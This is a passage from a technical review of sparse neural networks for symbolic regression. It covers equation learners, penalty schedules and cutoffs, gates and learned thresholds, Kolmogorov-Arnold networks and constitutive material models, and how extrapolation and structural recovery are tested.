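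A proximal step after an Adam step changes the balance between the data slope and the penalty. It shrinks every weight by ηλ, while Adam divides only the data slope by s, so a surviving weight can settle where its data slope is λs instead of λ. If noise from small random batches keeps s near 0.01, the effective penalty strength is a hundredth of the stated one. *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2021) corrects for this with a weighted proximal step, which for L1 gives each weight its own threshold, ηλ/(s + ε).

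### The equation learner's three phases

Martius and Lampert trained the original equation learner in 2016 without a proximal step. They divided the T training steps into three phases:

- Until T/4 there is no penalty.
- From T/4 to 19T/20 the L1 penalty is on.
- For the last twentieth the penalty is off again. Weights that are smaller than 0.001 in magnitude stay at zero, and the others are free to adjust. This is the refit.

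For the pendulum, training lasted 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), so the phases took 2,500, 7,000 and 500 epochs.

The reason for the unpenalised start is that an early penalty keeps weights from changing sign. The L1 slope has a constant size, but the data slope of a weight depends on the other weights along the same path through the network, and these are often small. Suppose that a term's coefficient is the product ab, that its best value is 1, and that the loss is

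½(ab − 1)² + 0.1(|a| + |b|)

Suppose the random starting weights are a = −0.05 and b = 0.08, so a has the wrong sign. At first the data error and the penalty both push a up towards zero. Just above zero they push in opposite directions, and a returns to zero because the penalty's slope is 0.1 while the data error's is at most 0.08. The weight b then has no effect on the output, so the penalty reduces it to zero as well. Training ends with no term in the formula and a loss of 0.50, although a = b = 0.95 would have given a loss of 0.19. Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018), in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, describe such weights as "trapped" at zero.

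If λ is zero at first, a passes through zero and both weights settle near 1. Once the penalty is on, they fall to about 0.95 and the coefficient ab falls to 0.89, so the term survives but is 11% too small. Martius and Lampert explained that the last phase is needed because a penalised network systematically underestimates the function's values. In the example, the refit returns the coefficient to 1.

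Sahoo and colleagues kept the schedule and explained that they could ignore the jumps around zero because the last phase sets small weights to zero anyway. This works only if the jumping weights stay below the cutoff in absolute value. A weight that alternates between 0.0004 and −0.0006 stays below a cutoff of 0.001, but with a penalty step of 0.004, a useless weight could alternate between 0.0025 and −0.0015 and survive. The sparse structure also has to settle before the cutoff is applied, so both papers advise against stopping training early. The exact timing of the phase changes mattered little in Martius and Lampert's experiments.

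Later equation learners often shorten the schedule. In *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) penalised their test networks from the start for 2,000 iterations. They then fixed the small weights at zero and trained the rest for 10,000 iterations without the penalty, with a step size one tenth as large. To make the result depend less on the starting weights, they put several copies of each function in every layer (four squaring units, for example), so that each term has more than one chance to survive.

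### The smoothed L0.5 penalty

Kim and colleagues also replaced L1 with the smoothed L0.5 penalty that Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon later used for wind speeds. For weights smaller than a, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.01, this penalty replaces √|w| with a curve that is flat at zero. At w = 0.0001, the slope of √|w| is 50, while the slope of the smoothed curve is 0.12. The smoothed slope never exceeds about 5.3, so a single step cannot move a small weight far past zero. Powers of 0.3 and 0.7 brought no significant overall improvement over 0.5.

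If the loss counts half the data error and λ is 0.005, the value Kim and colleagues use, a term whose coefficient would be 0.01 without the penalty shrinks to about 0.0014 rather than zero, so a cutoff is still needed to remove it.

### Cutoffs that are too high or too low

A cutoff that is too low leaves false terms in the formula, while one that is too high deletes true terms, and the refit then adjusts the remaining terms to compensate as far as possible. Sometimes no cutoff separates the true terms from the false ones. Kim and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a mass on a spring one time step ahead. Its formula for the velocity v contained two small terms, 0.0037vz and 0.0133z², where z is a number that encodes the spring's stiffness. The first is a true correction, which a more exact calculation gives with a coefficient of about 0.0046. The second has no counterpart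 in the physics, and they suggested that another round of thresholding would probably remove it. But any cutoff on the coefficients high enough to delete 0.0133z² would also delete 0.0037vz, because its coefficient is smaller.

The best cutoff also depends on the earlier penalty. Alaoui Abdellaoui and Mehrkanoon applied different cutoffs to their penalised wind-speed networks and refitted each result. The error was lowest with 94% of the weights at zero for Esbjerg and Odense, but with only 30% at zero for Roskilde. They suspected that the difference came from the penalty strength, which was 5 for the first two cities and 3 for Roskilde. A weaker penalty may leave unimportant weights too large for a cutoff to separate them from important ones. Their published formulas nevertheless come from networks with 98% of the weights at zero for all three cities. For Roskilde, that leaves about 35 of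 the 1,744 parameters, compared with about 1,200 in the most accurate version.

### Gradual penalties, gates and learned thresholds

A penalty can also grow gradually, which gives weights time to change sign without a separate first phase but requires choosing how long the increase lasts. Geisler and colleagues increased their penalty linearly from zero over the first 5,000 of 30,000 epochs.

Multiplying each weight by a gate avoids both the shrinkage and the cutoff. A gate of 0 removes the weight, and a gate of 1 keeps it unchanged. Gradient descent cannot train a plain on-off switch, so during training the gate is a random number. The program draws a number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, then sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1, which makes exact zeros and ones common. Training adjusts how likely each gate is to be nonzero, and the penalty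 is the expected number of nonzero gates, a relaxed form of L0.

Kim and colleagues compared gates with the smoothed L0.5 penalty on ten simple formulas, with 20 runs for each. Gates produced the right formula more often for eight of them and equally often for one. For x³, gates succeeded in 5% of runs and the L0.5 penalty in 30%. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2022) then adopted gates as their standard method in *Deep Learning and Symbolic Regression for Discovering Parametric Equations*, although gates double the number of trainable parameters.

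*SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2025) trains a threshold t along with each weight w, starting at t = 0. The network uses w if |w| is greater than t and uses 0 otherwise. Training continues to adjust both w and t after a weight has dropped out, so the weight can come back, which a fixed cutoff followed by a refit does not allow. An extra loss term, proportional to the average of exp(−t), pushes the thresholds up. This term fades out as the share of removed weights approaches a target the user chooses.

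In a test on simulated particle collisions with a target of 90%, the network reached the target after about 100 of 200 epochs. Across many such trials, SymbolNet gave more accurate formulas for their length than an equation learner with separate phases and a fixed cutoff. Tsoi and colleagues wanted compact formulas for fast hardware, and their data had no known true equation, so the comparison covers only accuracy and length. The user still has to choose a target share instead of a cutoff.

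### Pruning by size or by contribution

Cutoffs on the size of a weight assume that a small weight has a small effect. In a network of different functions this often fails. Suppose that x runs evenly from 0 to 10 and the output layer contains

0.02x³ + 0.5 sin x

Pruning by size removes the cubic term first because its weight, 0.02, is smaller. At x = 10 the cubic term contributes 20, whereas the sine never contributes more than 0.5.

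Jacobson and colleagues designed nn-EQL (October 2026) to avoid this mistake. It scores a connection by the size of its weight times the average activation of the unit that it comes from:

score = |weight × average activation|

Over this range, x³ averages 250 and sin x averages 0.18, so their scores are 5.0 and 0.09. Pruning by contribution removes the sine term and keeps the cubic term.

The published score has a weakness of its own, because it averages the activation with its sign. Positive and negative values can cancel. Take the formula y = 1.5x² + 0.8 sin x with a small false term added:

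ŷ = 1.5x² + 0.8 sin x + 0.02 exp x

For x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of sin x is zero. The contribution scores are 0.5 for x², 0 for the sine and 0.024 for the exponential. Pruning by contribution would therefore remove the true sine first, while pruning by size would correctly remove the exponential. Averaging the absolute activation instead gives the sine a score of 0.37, which solves the problem in this case. Jacobson and colleagues use absolute values in a later check on the finished formula, which cannot include terms already pruned. The risk is greatest for odd functions such as x, x³ and sin x when the user has centred the inputs on zero, a common step in preparing data.

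nn-EQL removes connections in rounds, and it trains on the data error alone, without an L1 penalty. Among its example settings are 5,001 epochs of initial training and rounds that each prune 10% of the connections and retrain for 500 epochs, until 90% are gone. If each round removes a tenth of what remains, this takes 22 rounds. The retraining lets the surviving weights adapt before the next scores are computed. Every round produces a formula, and the program ranks them by

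(N/2) log(mean squared error) + λ × number of connections

where N is the number of data points and lower is better. Here λ is a price per connection, typically between 0.25 and 1, and has no influence on the weights during training. With 1,000 data points and λ = 1, removing one connection improves the ranking as long as the squared error rises by less than 0.2%.

Geisler and colleagues prune their network when two parts depend on the same deformation measures, deleting the one that contributes less to the total energy over the training data. In one test, the true energy had two parts. Without pruning, the L1 penalty left three parts, two of which depended on the same measure. With pruning, the network ended with the correct two. The loss jumped when pruning began, at around 10,000 epochs, but soon fell below its earlier level, and the final error was 0.4%. They also tried penalizing similarity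 between the parts, but this made training unstable and produced false terms.

### The complete procedure

The steps below combine these methods. Italics mark each choice that can change the final support.

1. Choose *the candidate terms*, *the number of layers and copies of each unit*, and *the scaling of the inputs*. Set some data aside for comparing formulas.
2. Draw the starting weights with *a seed*.
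3. Train on the data error alone for *a chosen number of steps*, so that weights can change sign.
4. Switch on *the type of penalty* at *a penalty strength λ*, either at once or along *a ramp*. (nn-EQL skips this step.)
5. Train until the set of small weights stops changing. *The optimiser* and *its step size* determine how fast each weight shrinks. With L1, a proximal step after each update gives exact zeros, and *its threshold* has to match the optimiser.
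6. Remove connections by *size or contribution*, using *a cutoff* or *a share to remove per round*. Gates and learned thresholds do this during step 5, and the user sets *the strength of the gate penalty* or *the target share* instead.
7. Refit the surviving weights with λ = 0 and the removed ones held at zero, usually with a smaller step size.
8. Either stop here or repeat steps 6 and 7 until the network reaches *a final sparsity*, saving the formula from each round.
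9. Repeat the training with other seeds and penalty strengths, and select a formula by *a rule that weighs error against length*.
10. Multiply out the weights and write down the formula. Software may drop very small coefficients at this point, so *the rounding tolerance* acts as a last cutoff. In nn-EQL's example settings it is 0.001.

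## Network designs that yield formulas

The design of a network determines which formulas it can express, and penalties and cutoffs can only select among those. The design also determines how much work it takes to turn the trained weights into a written equation. Equation learners nest general functions inside one another, while constitutive networks add up terms from mechanics. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn curves, which a program then matches to named functions. The recent network of Geisler and colleagues also learns curves, but without this matching step.

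### Equation learners

An equation learner takes the measured variables as inputs, and the functions of its units are fixed. A sine or identity unit takes one weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, while a multiplication unit takes two and returns their product. In the original 2016 design, the last layer computes another weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases, but Martius and Lampert put the L1 penalty only on the weights.

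Martius and Lampert allowed only two factors per multiplication, so that the depth of the network limits the degree of any polynomial in the formula. With two hidden layers, the highest power is x⁴. Identity units pass a value on unchanged, which lets a simple formula skip a layer. They left out square roots and logarithms because these functions do not accept negative inputs.

To read off the formula, one writes down what each surviving unit computes and substitutes it into the next layer. Suppose that pruning has left three units in the first layer:

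h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ (identity)

h₂ = sin x₁ (sine)

h₃ = x₁ · x₂ (multiplication)

In the second layer, a single multiplication unit remains, and its product is the prediction:

ŷ = (h₁ + h₂)(h₁ + h₃)

The network has ten nonzero weights: five in the first layer, four in the second and one at the output. Substitution gives

ŷ = (x₁ + 2x₂ + sin x₁)(x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂)

and multiplying out gives eight terms:

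ŷ = x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 4x₂² + x₁²x₂ + 2x₁x₂² + x₁ sin x₁ + 2x₂ sin x₁ + x₁x₂ sin x₁

If each of the two sums that enter the last multiplication has a bias of 0.1, the expanded formula gains terms in x₁, x₂ and sin x₁ and a constant, for a total of twelve terms. The penalty stays the same because it excludes biases, and the cutoff does not remove them. Repeated multiplication increases the number of terms further. If one multiplication unit squares x₁ + x₂ + 1 and a second one squares the result, seven weights and two biases produce (x₁ + x₂ + 1)⁴, which has 15 terms when expanded.

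An L1 penalty on the weights therefore favours short networks, but a short network can have a long expanded formula. The factored version is usually better to report because it is shorter and shows that the coefficients depend on one another. In the example with eight terms, changing the single weight of 2 alters four coefficients. Anyone reporting a count of surviving terms has to specify which version they counted.

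Sahoo and colleagues added division in 2018. A quotient a/b and its slope both grow without limit as b approaches zero, which can destabilize gradient descent. Measurements of a real system never lie exactly where b is zero, so the researchers allowed only positive denominators. They also placed division units only in the output layer. Each unit returns a/b if b exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. An extra penalty, max(θ − b, 0), pushes denominators above the threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and falls to about 0.01 after 10,000 epochs, so the division becomes almost exact during training.

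A formula whose denominators stay away from zero on the training data can still divide by zero elsewhere. Sahoo and colleagues therefore drew random inputs every 50 epochs from the wider range in which they wanted to use the formula. These points had no measured outputs and served only to train the network to avoid small denominators and outputs beyond ±10.

One test formula was sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1). A sine unit computes the numerator, and a multiplication unit that receives x₂ twice computes the square in the denominator. The same network cannot express sin(x₁/x₂) exactly, because the division would have to come before the sine.

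### Stretch, shear and strain energy

A constitutive network relates the deformation of a material to the stress in it, and its inputs are standard quantities from mechanics. For a block of rubber, the stretch r is the deformed length divided by the original length, so r = 1.5 means the block is 50% longer and r = 0.5 means it is compressed to half its original length. (Mechanics papers write the stretch as λ, but here λ is the penalty strength.) In shear, the top of the block slides sideways relative to the bottom. The amount of shear, γ, is the sideways shift divided by the height.

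Apart from a rotation, any deformation consists of stretches r₁, r₂ and r₃ along three perpendicular directions. These are the principal stretches. Two quantities summarise them:

I₁ = r₁² + r₂² + r₃²

I₂ = r₁²r₂² + r₂²r₃² + r₃²r₁²

I₁ measures how much lengths have changed. I₂ does the same for areas, since r₁r₂ is the factor by which the area of one face of the block changes. Both are called invariants because turning the block or the coordinate axes does not change them. Without deformation both equal 3, so formulas use I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3.

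Rubber and brain tissue barely change their volume, which means that r₁r₂r₃ = 1. If such a block is pulled to a stretch r in one direction, it shrinks to 1/√r in the other two, and the invariants are

I₁ = r² + 2/r, I₂ = 2r + 1/r²

In shear, both invariants equal 3 + γ².

The strain energy ψ is the energy that deformation stores in each unit of a material's volume. The stress is the rate at which this energy rises as the deformation increases. Constitutive networks compute the energy and differentiate it to get the stress. A network that predicted the stress directly could describe an impossible material, one that releases more energy than it took to deform.

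### The eight-term constitutive network

The network that McCulloch and colleagues studied takes I₁ − 3 and I₂ − 3 as inputs. Its first layer computes the first and second power of each, and its second layer applies either the identity or an exponential. The energy is the sum of the eight results:

ψ = c₁(I₁ − 3) + c₂[exp(a₂(I₁ − 3)) − 1]

+ c₃(I₁ − 3)² + c₄[exp(a₄(I₁ − 3)²) − 1]

+ c₅(I₂ − 3) + c₆[exp(a₆(I₂ − 3)) − 1]

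+ c₇(I₂ − 3)² + c₈[exp(a₈(I₂ − 3)²) − 1]

Subtracting 1 from each exponential makes the energy zero when there is no deformation. Training determines the eight coefficients c and the four rates a, and the penalty applies to the network's weights. Each term has its own path from input to output, so the terms never multiply one another, which avoids the expansion problem of the equation learner. To read the formula, one copies at most twelve numbers from the network.

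Several established material laws keep only one or two of the coefficients:

- c₁ alone gives the neo-Hookean law.
- c₅ alone gives the Blatz-Ko law.
- c₁ and c₅ together give the Mooney-Rivlin law, a popular model for rubber.

For the Mooney-Rivlin law, the stress is 2(r − 1/r²)(c₁ + c₅/r) in tension and compression and 2γ(c₁ + c₅) in shear. The table shows what this means for three materials, with the coefficients and the stress in the same units:

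| Law | Coefficients | Tension, r = 1.5 | Compression, r = 0.5 | Shear, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neo-Hookean | c₁ = 1 | 2.11 | −7.0 | 1.0 |
| Blatz-Ko | c₅ = 1 | 1.41 | −14.0 | 1.0 |
| Mooney-Rivlin | c₁ = c₅ = 0.5 | 1.76 | −10.5 | 1.0 |

All three laws give the same stress in shear, where the two terms are exactly collinear, so no penalty could identify the right one from shear data alone. The laws differ in compression, where Blatz-Ko gives twice as much stress as neo-Hookean.

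Other terms overlap less obviously. When the rate a₂ is small, exp(a₂(I₁ − 3)) − 1 nearly equals a₂(I₁ − 3), so the exponential term can replace the linear one. With a₂ = 0.1, the two differ by no more than 3% for stretches between 1 and 1.5. A penalty that includes the rates increases this overlap because it pushes a₂ towards zero.

### A network of stretch powers

McCulloch and colleagues compared this design with a network that uses the principal stretches directly. It also has eight terms, all of the same form:

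r₁ⁿ + r₂ⁿ + r₃ⁿ − 3, with n = 2, 4, 6, 8, −2, −4, −6 and −8

The user fixes the exponents, so the stress is a weighted sum of known functions, and training is a linear regression with only eight coefficients to find. Its squared error has no false minima, while the rates inside the other network's exponentials can create them. For a material of constant volume, the n = 2 term equals I₁ − 3 and the n = −2 term equals I₂ − 3. The Mooney-Rivlin law and its two special cases are the only models that both networks contain.

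The stretch powers are easier to fit but harder to distinguish. For each network, McCulloch and colleagues took all 28 pairs of terms, generated artificial tension, compression and shear data from each pair, and plotted how the error changed with the two coefficients. For most pairs of stretch powers, the plots showed a long, narrow valley along which one coefficient can change a great deal with little increase in error. The invariant-based network had fewer such valleys, especially after they scaled the three kinds of test to equal weight, but scaling did not solve the problem for the stretch powers.

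All 56 pairs had a single minimum. For the invariant-based network this was guaranteed, because McCulloch and colleagues fixed the rates inside the exponentials, which makes this network linear in its remaining weights as well. The plots therefore show collinear terms but not the false minima that can occur when the rates are also trained.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, the units only add. The functions are on the connections, and each connection has its own learned function φ of one variable. A unit j in the first hidden layer computes

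uⱼ = φ₁ⱼ(x₁) + φ₂ⱼ(x₂) + …

and further layers apply new functions to these sums. Addition is less restrictive than it may seem, because squares can turn sums into products:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Later versions nevertheless include multiplication units, which need fewer curves to represent a product.

Each φ is usually a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, plus a fixed smooth function. Training adjusts about a dozen numbers per curve. Setting one of them to zero changes only part of the curve, so sparsity has to apply to whole connections. The original KAN removed unneeded connections in a separate step after training. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, instead multiplied each connection by a trainable gate and penalised the expected number of open gates. Kim and colleagues used similar gates in equation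 learners. Gates on the connections were not enough alone, but when training also determined how many layers to use, the network became much smaller and was at least as accurate as the alternatives.

The remaining curves still need names. The standard method samples each curve at many points and fits every function g in a library to it, in the form

a · g(bx + c) + d

It then replaces the curve with the best match. If the data come from y = sin x₁ + x₂², a trained KAN typically contains one curve shaped like a sine and one shaped like a parabola, and the matching step turns them into the correct formula.

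### Why matching curves one at a time can fail

A curve covers only the range of inputs that reach it, and on a short range different functions can look alike. Between 0 and 1, the function

0.84(x + 0.51)² + 0.80

matches exp x with an R² above 0.999. A slightly inaccurate spline could be closer to the square than to the exponential. At x = 3 the square gives about 11, while exp x is 20.

The fitting can also go wrong because the loss for b and c has local minima, as Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. The result therefore depends on where the search starts, and another function can fit better than a sine just because the search did not find the sine's frequency.

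Matching each curve separately also ignores how the rest of the network uses its output. Suppose the next layer computes exp(5u), where u is the first curve's output. An error of 0.02 in u would hardly be visible in a plot of the first curve, but it changes the next layer's output by about 10%. Sovrano and colleagues note that later curves may then have to compensate for an early mistake, which can make the true formula unreachable.

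Sometimes the curves do not correspond to any familiar functions. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN with a multiplication unit on y = sin(x)/x. The predictions were accurate, but no short expression from their library matched any of the active curves. The reason is that a product can be split in many ways. For any function g that is never zero,

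sin(x)/x = [g(x) sin x] · [1/(x g(x))]

Every g gives the same data error, so ordinary training does not favour the simple choice g = 1. If the network has learned another split, no matching procedure can recover sin x and 1/x separately.

### Choosing the functions during training

The softly symbolified KAN, which Bagrow and Bongard first posted in December 2025, puts the library inside each connection. A curve starts as a weighted sum of named functions, such as x, sin x, 1/x and log|x|, together with polynomials, sines and cosines of several frequencies, and a spline. Each named function has its own gate and coefficient, and a single gate controls the whole spline. Training minimises

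½ log(mean squared error) + β × k × log(n)/(2n)

where n is the number of data points, β is the penalty strength and k is the expected number of parameters behind open gates. A named function counts as one parameter and a spline as 15 in their main tests. With 1,000 data points and β = 1, a named function has to lower the mean squared error by about 0.7% to be worth keeping, while a spline has to lower it by about 10%. The spline therefore survives only where the named functions fit poorly. After training, a gate stays open if its probability of being nonzero is above one half.

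For sin(x)/x, this network found the two simple factors. On concrete strength measurements, it kept 61 curves and no splines, while the ordinary KAN had 448 curves. Its R² was 0.894, compared with 0.915 for the ordinary KAN. For 78% of its active curves, a single library function could reproduce the curve to within 1%, but this was true of none of the ordinary KAN's curves. This comparison somewhat favours the new network because the functions used for matching overlap with those it trained on.

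The penalty can also reduce accuracy. Bagrow and Bongard tested ten known formulas with three network layouts each. The ordinary KAN had a median error of at most 1% of the output's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 cases, and the softly symbolified KAN did in 23. The gap was largest on sin(x²)cos(x) − 1 with the largest layout, where R² was 0.80 for the softly symbolified KAN and 1.00 for the ordinary one.

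Sovrano and colleagues kept the ordinary KAN but changed how it receives its functions. Their greedy method, published in March 2026, converts one connection at a time:

1. Pick the most important connection that still has a learned curve.
2. Replace the curve with one function from the library and train the whole network for 100 steps.
3. Record the error on held-out data, then restore the earlier weights.
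4. Repeat this for every function in the library, and keep the one with the lowest error.

With a library of 25 functions, the greedy method takes 2,500 training steps per connection. A faster variant starts with a weighted mixture of all 25 functions on every connection, narrows each mixture to five during training, and applies the greedy method only to those five. For some equations, this variant produced no usable result, possibly because it discarded good functions before their weights had separated from the rest.

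The tests covered ten physics equations and varied the network's width, the penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds. Judging functions by their effect on the whole network gave the lowest median error for seven equations. The median error fell most from 9.49 to 0.021, but that comparison also replaced the splines with another type of curve. With splines in both cases, it fell to 0.033, so the selection method accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For the other three equations, matching curves separately gave the lowest median error, again with the other type of curve.

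These results measure prediction error, not whether the methods recover the correct structure. The greedy method does not favor simple functions, because Sovrano and colleagues switched off the simplicity score in all their methods. It can still select a wrong function if the rest of the network adapts well to it.

### A sum of products of learned curves

Geisler and colleagues (November 2026) started from the observation that many material laws are sums of products, in which each factor depends on one measure of deformation. Their network writes the energy as

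ψ = a₁(I₁)b₁(I₂)c₁(J) + a₂(I₁)b₂(I₂)c₂(J) + …

where J = r₁r₂r₃ is the deformed volume divided by the original volume. They call each product a mode. A small neural network learns each factor as a curve, so the user does not supply a list of functions.

Learning products directly is difficult because when one factor is close to zero, the others receive almost no training signal. The network therefore adds the logarithms of the factors and takes the exponential of the sum. Each logarithm is the output of a small network multiplied by an amplitude, which the L1 penalty can push to zero. The logarithm is then zero too, so the factor equals 1 and drops out of the product without removing the other factors.

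The small network could lower the penalty by reducing its amplitude and enlarging its inner weights to compensate. Geisler and colleagues prevent this by rescaling one set of inner weights to a fixed length after every training step. A second penalty discourages modes that depend on all three measures. It is the product of the mode's three amplitudes, so it is zero if any of them is zero. For materials of constant volume, J drops out and the product has only two amplitudes.

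In their first test, the one in which pruning left the correct two parts, the true energy was

ψ = 0.5(I₁ − 3)² + 0.2(I₂ − 3)

The two remaining modes, one for each invariant, had curves close to the true functions. But Geisler and colleagues knew the formula and drew it over the learned curves. Someone studying an unknown material would see one rising, bending curve and one nearly straight line, and would still have to fit a function to each to get a short closed form. KANs have the same matching problem, but it is easier here because there are only a few curves and none feeds into another learned curve.

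In a second test, the volume could change, and the true energy contained the factors J^(−2/3) and J^(−4/3). A method with a fixed library would need both powers on its list. This network learned their shapes with reasonable accuracy, although the overall error was 2.6%. It divided another term in the true energy, proportional to (J − 1)², among more than one mode. The compression side of that term, where J is below 1, went into the two modes that also contained I₁ and I₂. Geisler and colleagues stress that such a decomposition is not unique, so someone who fits functions to these curves could get different terms from those that generated the data.

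The design can also represent only convex energies. The energy in the second test was not convex in I₁, I₂ and J, which may explain part of the error. Some couplings, such as exp((I₁ − 3)(I₂ − 3)), also cannot be written as a finite sum of products.

### What the user must know beforehand

| Design | Chosen in advance | Learned | Penalised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation learner | unit functions, number of layers | weights and biases | weights | nested formula |
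| Constitutive network | deformation measures, eight terms | coefficients and rates | weights | sum of at most eight terms |
| KAN with later matching | number of layers, library for matching | one curve per connection | connections | nested formula after matching |
| Softly symbolified KAN | number of layers, library | coefficients, gates, splines | parameters behind open gates | nested formula, possibly with splines |
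| Sum of products | deformation measures, convexity | curves of one variable | amplitudes and couplings | curves to inspect or fit |

The constitutive network requires the most prior knowledge and gives the most direct result. It suits materials because researchers have already proposed many laws for them. For a problem without such laws, an equation learner or a KAN needs less preparation, but its formula may be deeply nested.

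A network can only approximate a function that its library cannot express, and a low training error may hide the difference. *CANN–EUCLID* (Alheit, Kumar and Peirlinck, 2026) tested constitutive networks on simulated materials with known laws. When the library could express the law, the networks found the correct terms, including the rates inside exponentials. When the library lacked part of the law, the networks kept the law's available terms and approximated the rest with other functions from the library. The formula alone therefore does not show whether a surviving term is correct or a substitute.

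Learned curves can partly make up for functions missing from the library. Bagrow and Bongard removed 1/x from the library and trained their network on sin(x)/x again. In three of five runs, the spline learned 1/x almost exactly. They identified it by fitting 1/x to the spline afterwards, which worked only because they thought of trying that function. A strong penalty can also remove the spline, and then the missing function can't be recovered this way.

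Sovrano and colleagues point out that adding more functions to the library makes it harder to choose between those that fit almost equally well. Functions such as 1/x and log x also cause problems during training, because their magnitude grows without limit near zero and log x is undefined for negative numbers. A common remedy is to replace log x with log(|x| + ε), where ε is a small positive number. The substitute then appears in the final formula and, unlike log x, has a finite value at x = 0.

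## Whether the surviving terms are the true ones

Papers on these networks report three kinds of success. Prediction on held-out data means a low error on measurements left out of training but taken from the same range. Extrapolation means a low error outside that range. Structural recovery means the formula has the same terms as the true equation, which researchers can check only if they already know that equation.

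A formula can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In the running example, y = 1.5x² + 0.8 sin x, the five-term formula was accurate between −1 and 1 but far off at x = 8, and three of its terms were false.

### Tree-edit distance

Structural recovery can also be partial. Jacobson and colleagues measure it with the tree-edit distance, which treats a formula as a tree. Each operation or function is a node, and the quantities it acts on are the nodes below it. Without its coefficients, the true formula x² + sin x has six nodes: the plus sign, the power, its base x, its exponent 2, the sine and the x inside the sine.

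The distance is the smallest number of changes that turn the learned tree into the true one, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one node. Dividing by the number of nodes in the true formula gives the normalised distance:

| Learned formula | Changes needed | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| x² + sin x | none | 0 |
| x² + cos x | relabel the cosine | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| x² + x | insert a sine | 1/6 = 0.17 |
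| x² + x + x³ | delete x, relabel the power in x³ as a sine, delete its exponent | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The distance does not measure how well a formula fits. Replacing sin x with either x or cos x counts as one change, although near zero x is a good substitute and cos x is a bad one. The distance also depends on notation, because cos(x − π/2) equals sin x but has a different tree. If the comparison leaves out the coefficients, a distance of 0 means that the terms match, but their coefficients may still differ.

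### Extrapolation tests from 2016 to 2023

Martius and Lampert designed the original equation learner for extrapolation. For the pendulum they used 1,000 training points with noise of 0.01 and inputs between −2 and 2. They tested the network on new points from this range, on points outside it up to ±3 ("near"), and on points outside it up to ±4 ("far"). They also tried three artificial formulas with four inputs:

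- F-1: ⅓[sin(πx₁) + sin(2πx₂ + π/8) + x₂ − x₃x₄]
- F-2: ⅓[sin(πx₁) + x₂ cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²]
- F-3: ⅓[(1 + x₂) sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]

Here the training inputs lay between −1 and 1, and the far test extended to ±2. With four inputs, doubling the range multiplies the volume by 16, so nearly all of the larger region was new to the network. The table gives the typical (root mean square) errors:

| Target | Training range | Near | Far | Far, tanh network |
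|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.36 |
| F-1 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.92 |
| F-2 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.49 |
| F-3 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| F-3, no cosine units | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 | – |
| Pendulum on a cart | 0.010 | 0.062 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

In the training range, every error is about as large as the noise, so held-out data from that range could not have shown which formulas were wrong. The far test revealed the failure on F-3, where nine of ten runs had ended with the wrong terms. Martius and Lampert's selection rule favours simple formulas, and the correct formula would have been simpler, but training had not found it.

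The equations for the cart contain division, which the 2016 network could not express. In the near test, it did worse than the tanh network, whose error was 0.018. A network of known functions therefore does not generally extrapolate better than a tanh network if its library lacks the right operations.

F-2 shows that good extrapolation does not prove structural recovery either. The network that Martius and Lampert examined had only one hidden layer, so it could not multiply x₂ by a cosine. It added waves whose phase depends on x₂ instead. The constants they report, 1.21 and 0.41, fit a trigonometric identity, with θ = 2πx₁ + π/4:

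1.21[sin(θ + 0.41x₂) − sin(θ − 0.41x₂)] = 2.42 sin(0.41x₂) cos θ

For small x₂ the right-hand side is about 0.99x₂ cos θ. Over the far test range the substitution causes a typical error of about 0.02, close to the error in the table. The selection rule picked this formula because it needed five active units, while the true one needs at least six.

Sahoo and colleagues repeated the tests in 2018 with division units. All ten runs recovered both sin(πx₁)/(x₂² + 1) and F-3, and about half recovered a harder formula with a sine inside a cosine. On the cart, the median extrapolation error fell to 0.06, but the worst of the ten runs had an error of 4.20, compared with 0.96 for predicting zero everywhere.

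Sahoo and colleagues obtained these results by using 40 measured points from outside the training range to choose among more than a hundred trained networks. They also tested eight randomly generated expressions. Without the 40 points, their selection rule missed the right formula in most cases, and for one expression the median error was 0.27 instead of 0.02. Even with the points, the method failed on two of the eight expressions. Someone who cannot measure anything outside the training range should therefore expect worse results than the paper's best.

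Later tests of the same network were less favourable. Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2023), in *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models*, ran it 50 times on each of four systems. One was the resistance of two resistors in parallel, r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), with 500 noisy samples in which each resistor was at most 20 ohms. The network's median error between 20 and 40 ohms was 8.46. Their own network had a median error of 0.056 when it was also trained on known properties of the answer: swapping the resistors changes nothing, two equal resistors give half the value of one, and the total never exceeds either resistor. Without these constraints, its median error was 0.70. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since the older network could not use such constraints.

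Constraints improved extrapolation on three of the four systems but did not guarantee the right terms. One system was an iron ball near an electromagnet, and the reference formula for the force was the fraction −cx/(x² + d)³, with constants c and d. The best constrained formula extrapolated well but contained tanh functions nested three deep. In 34 of the 50 runs on this system, the constrained network collapsed to a constant.

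### nn-EQL on 31 known equations

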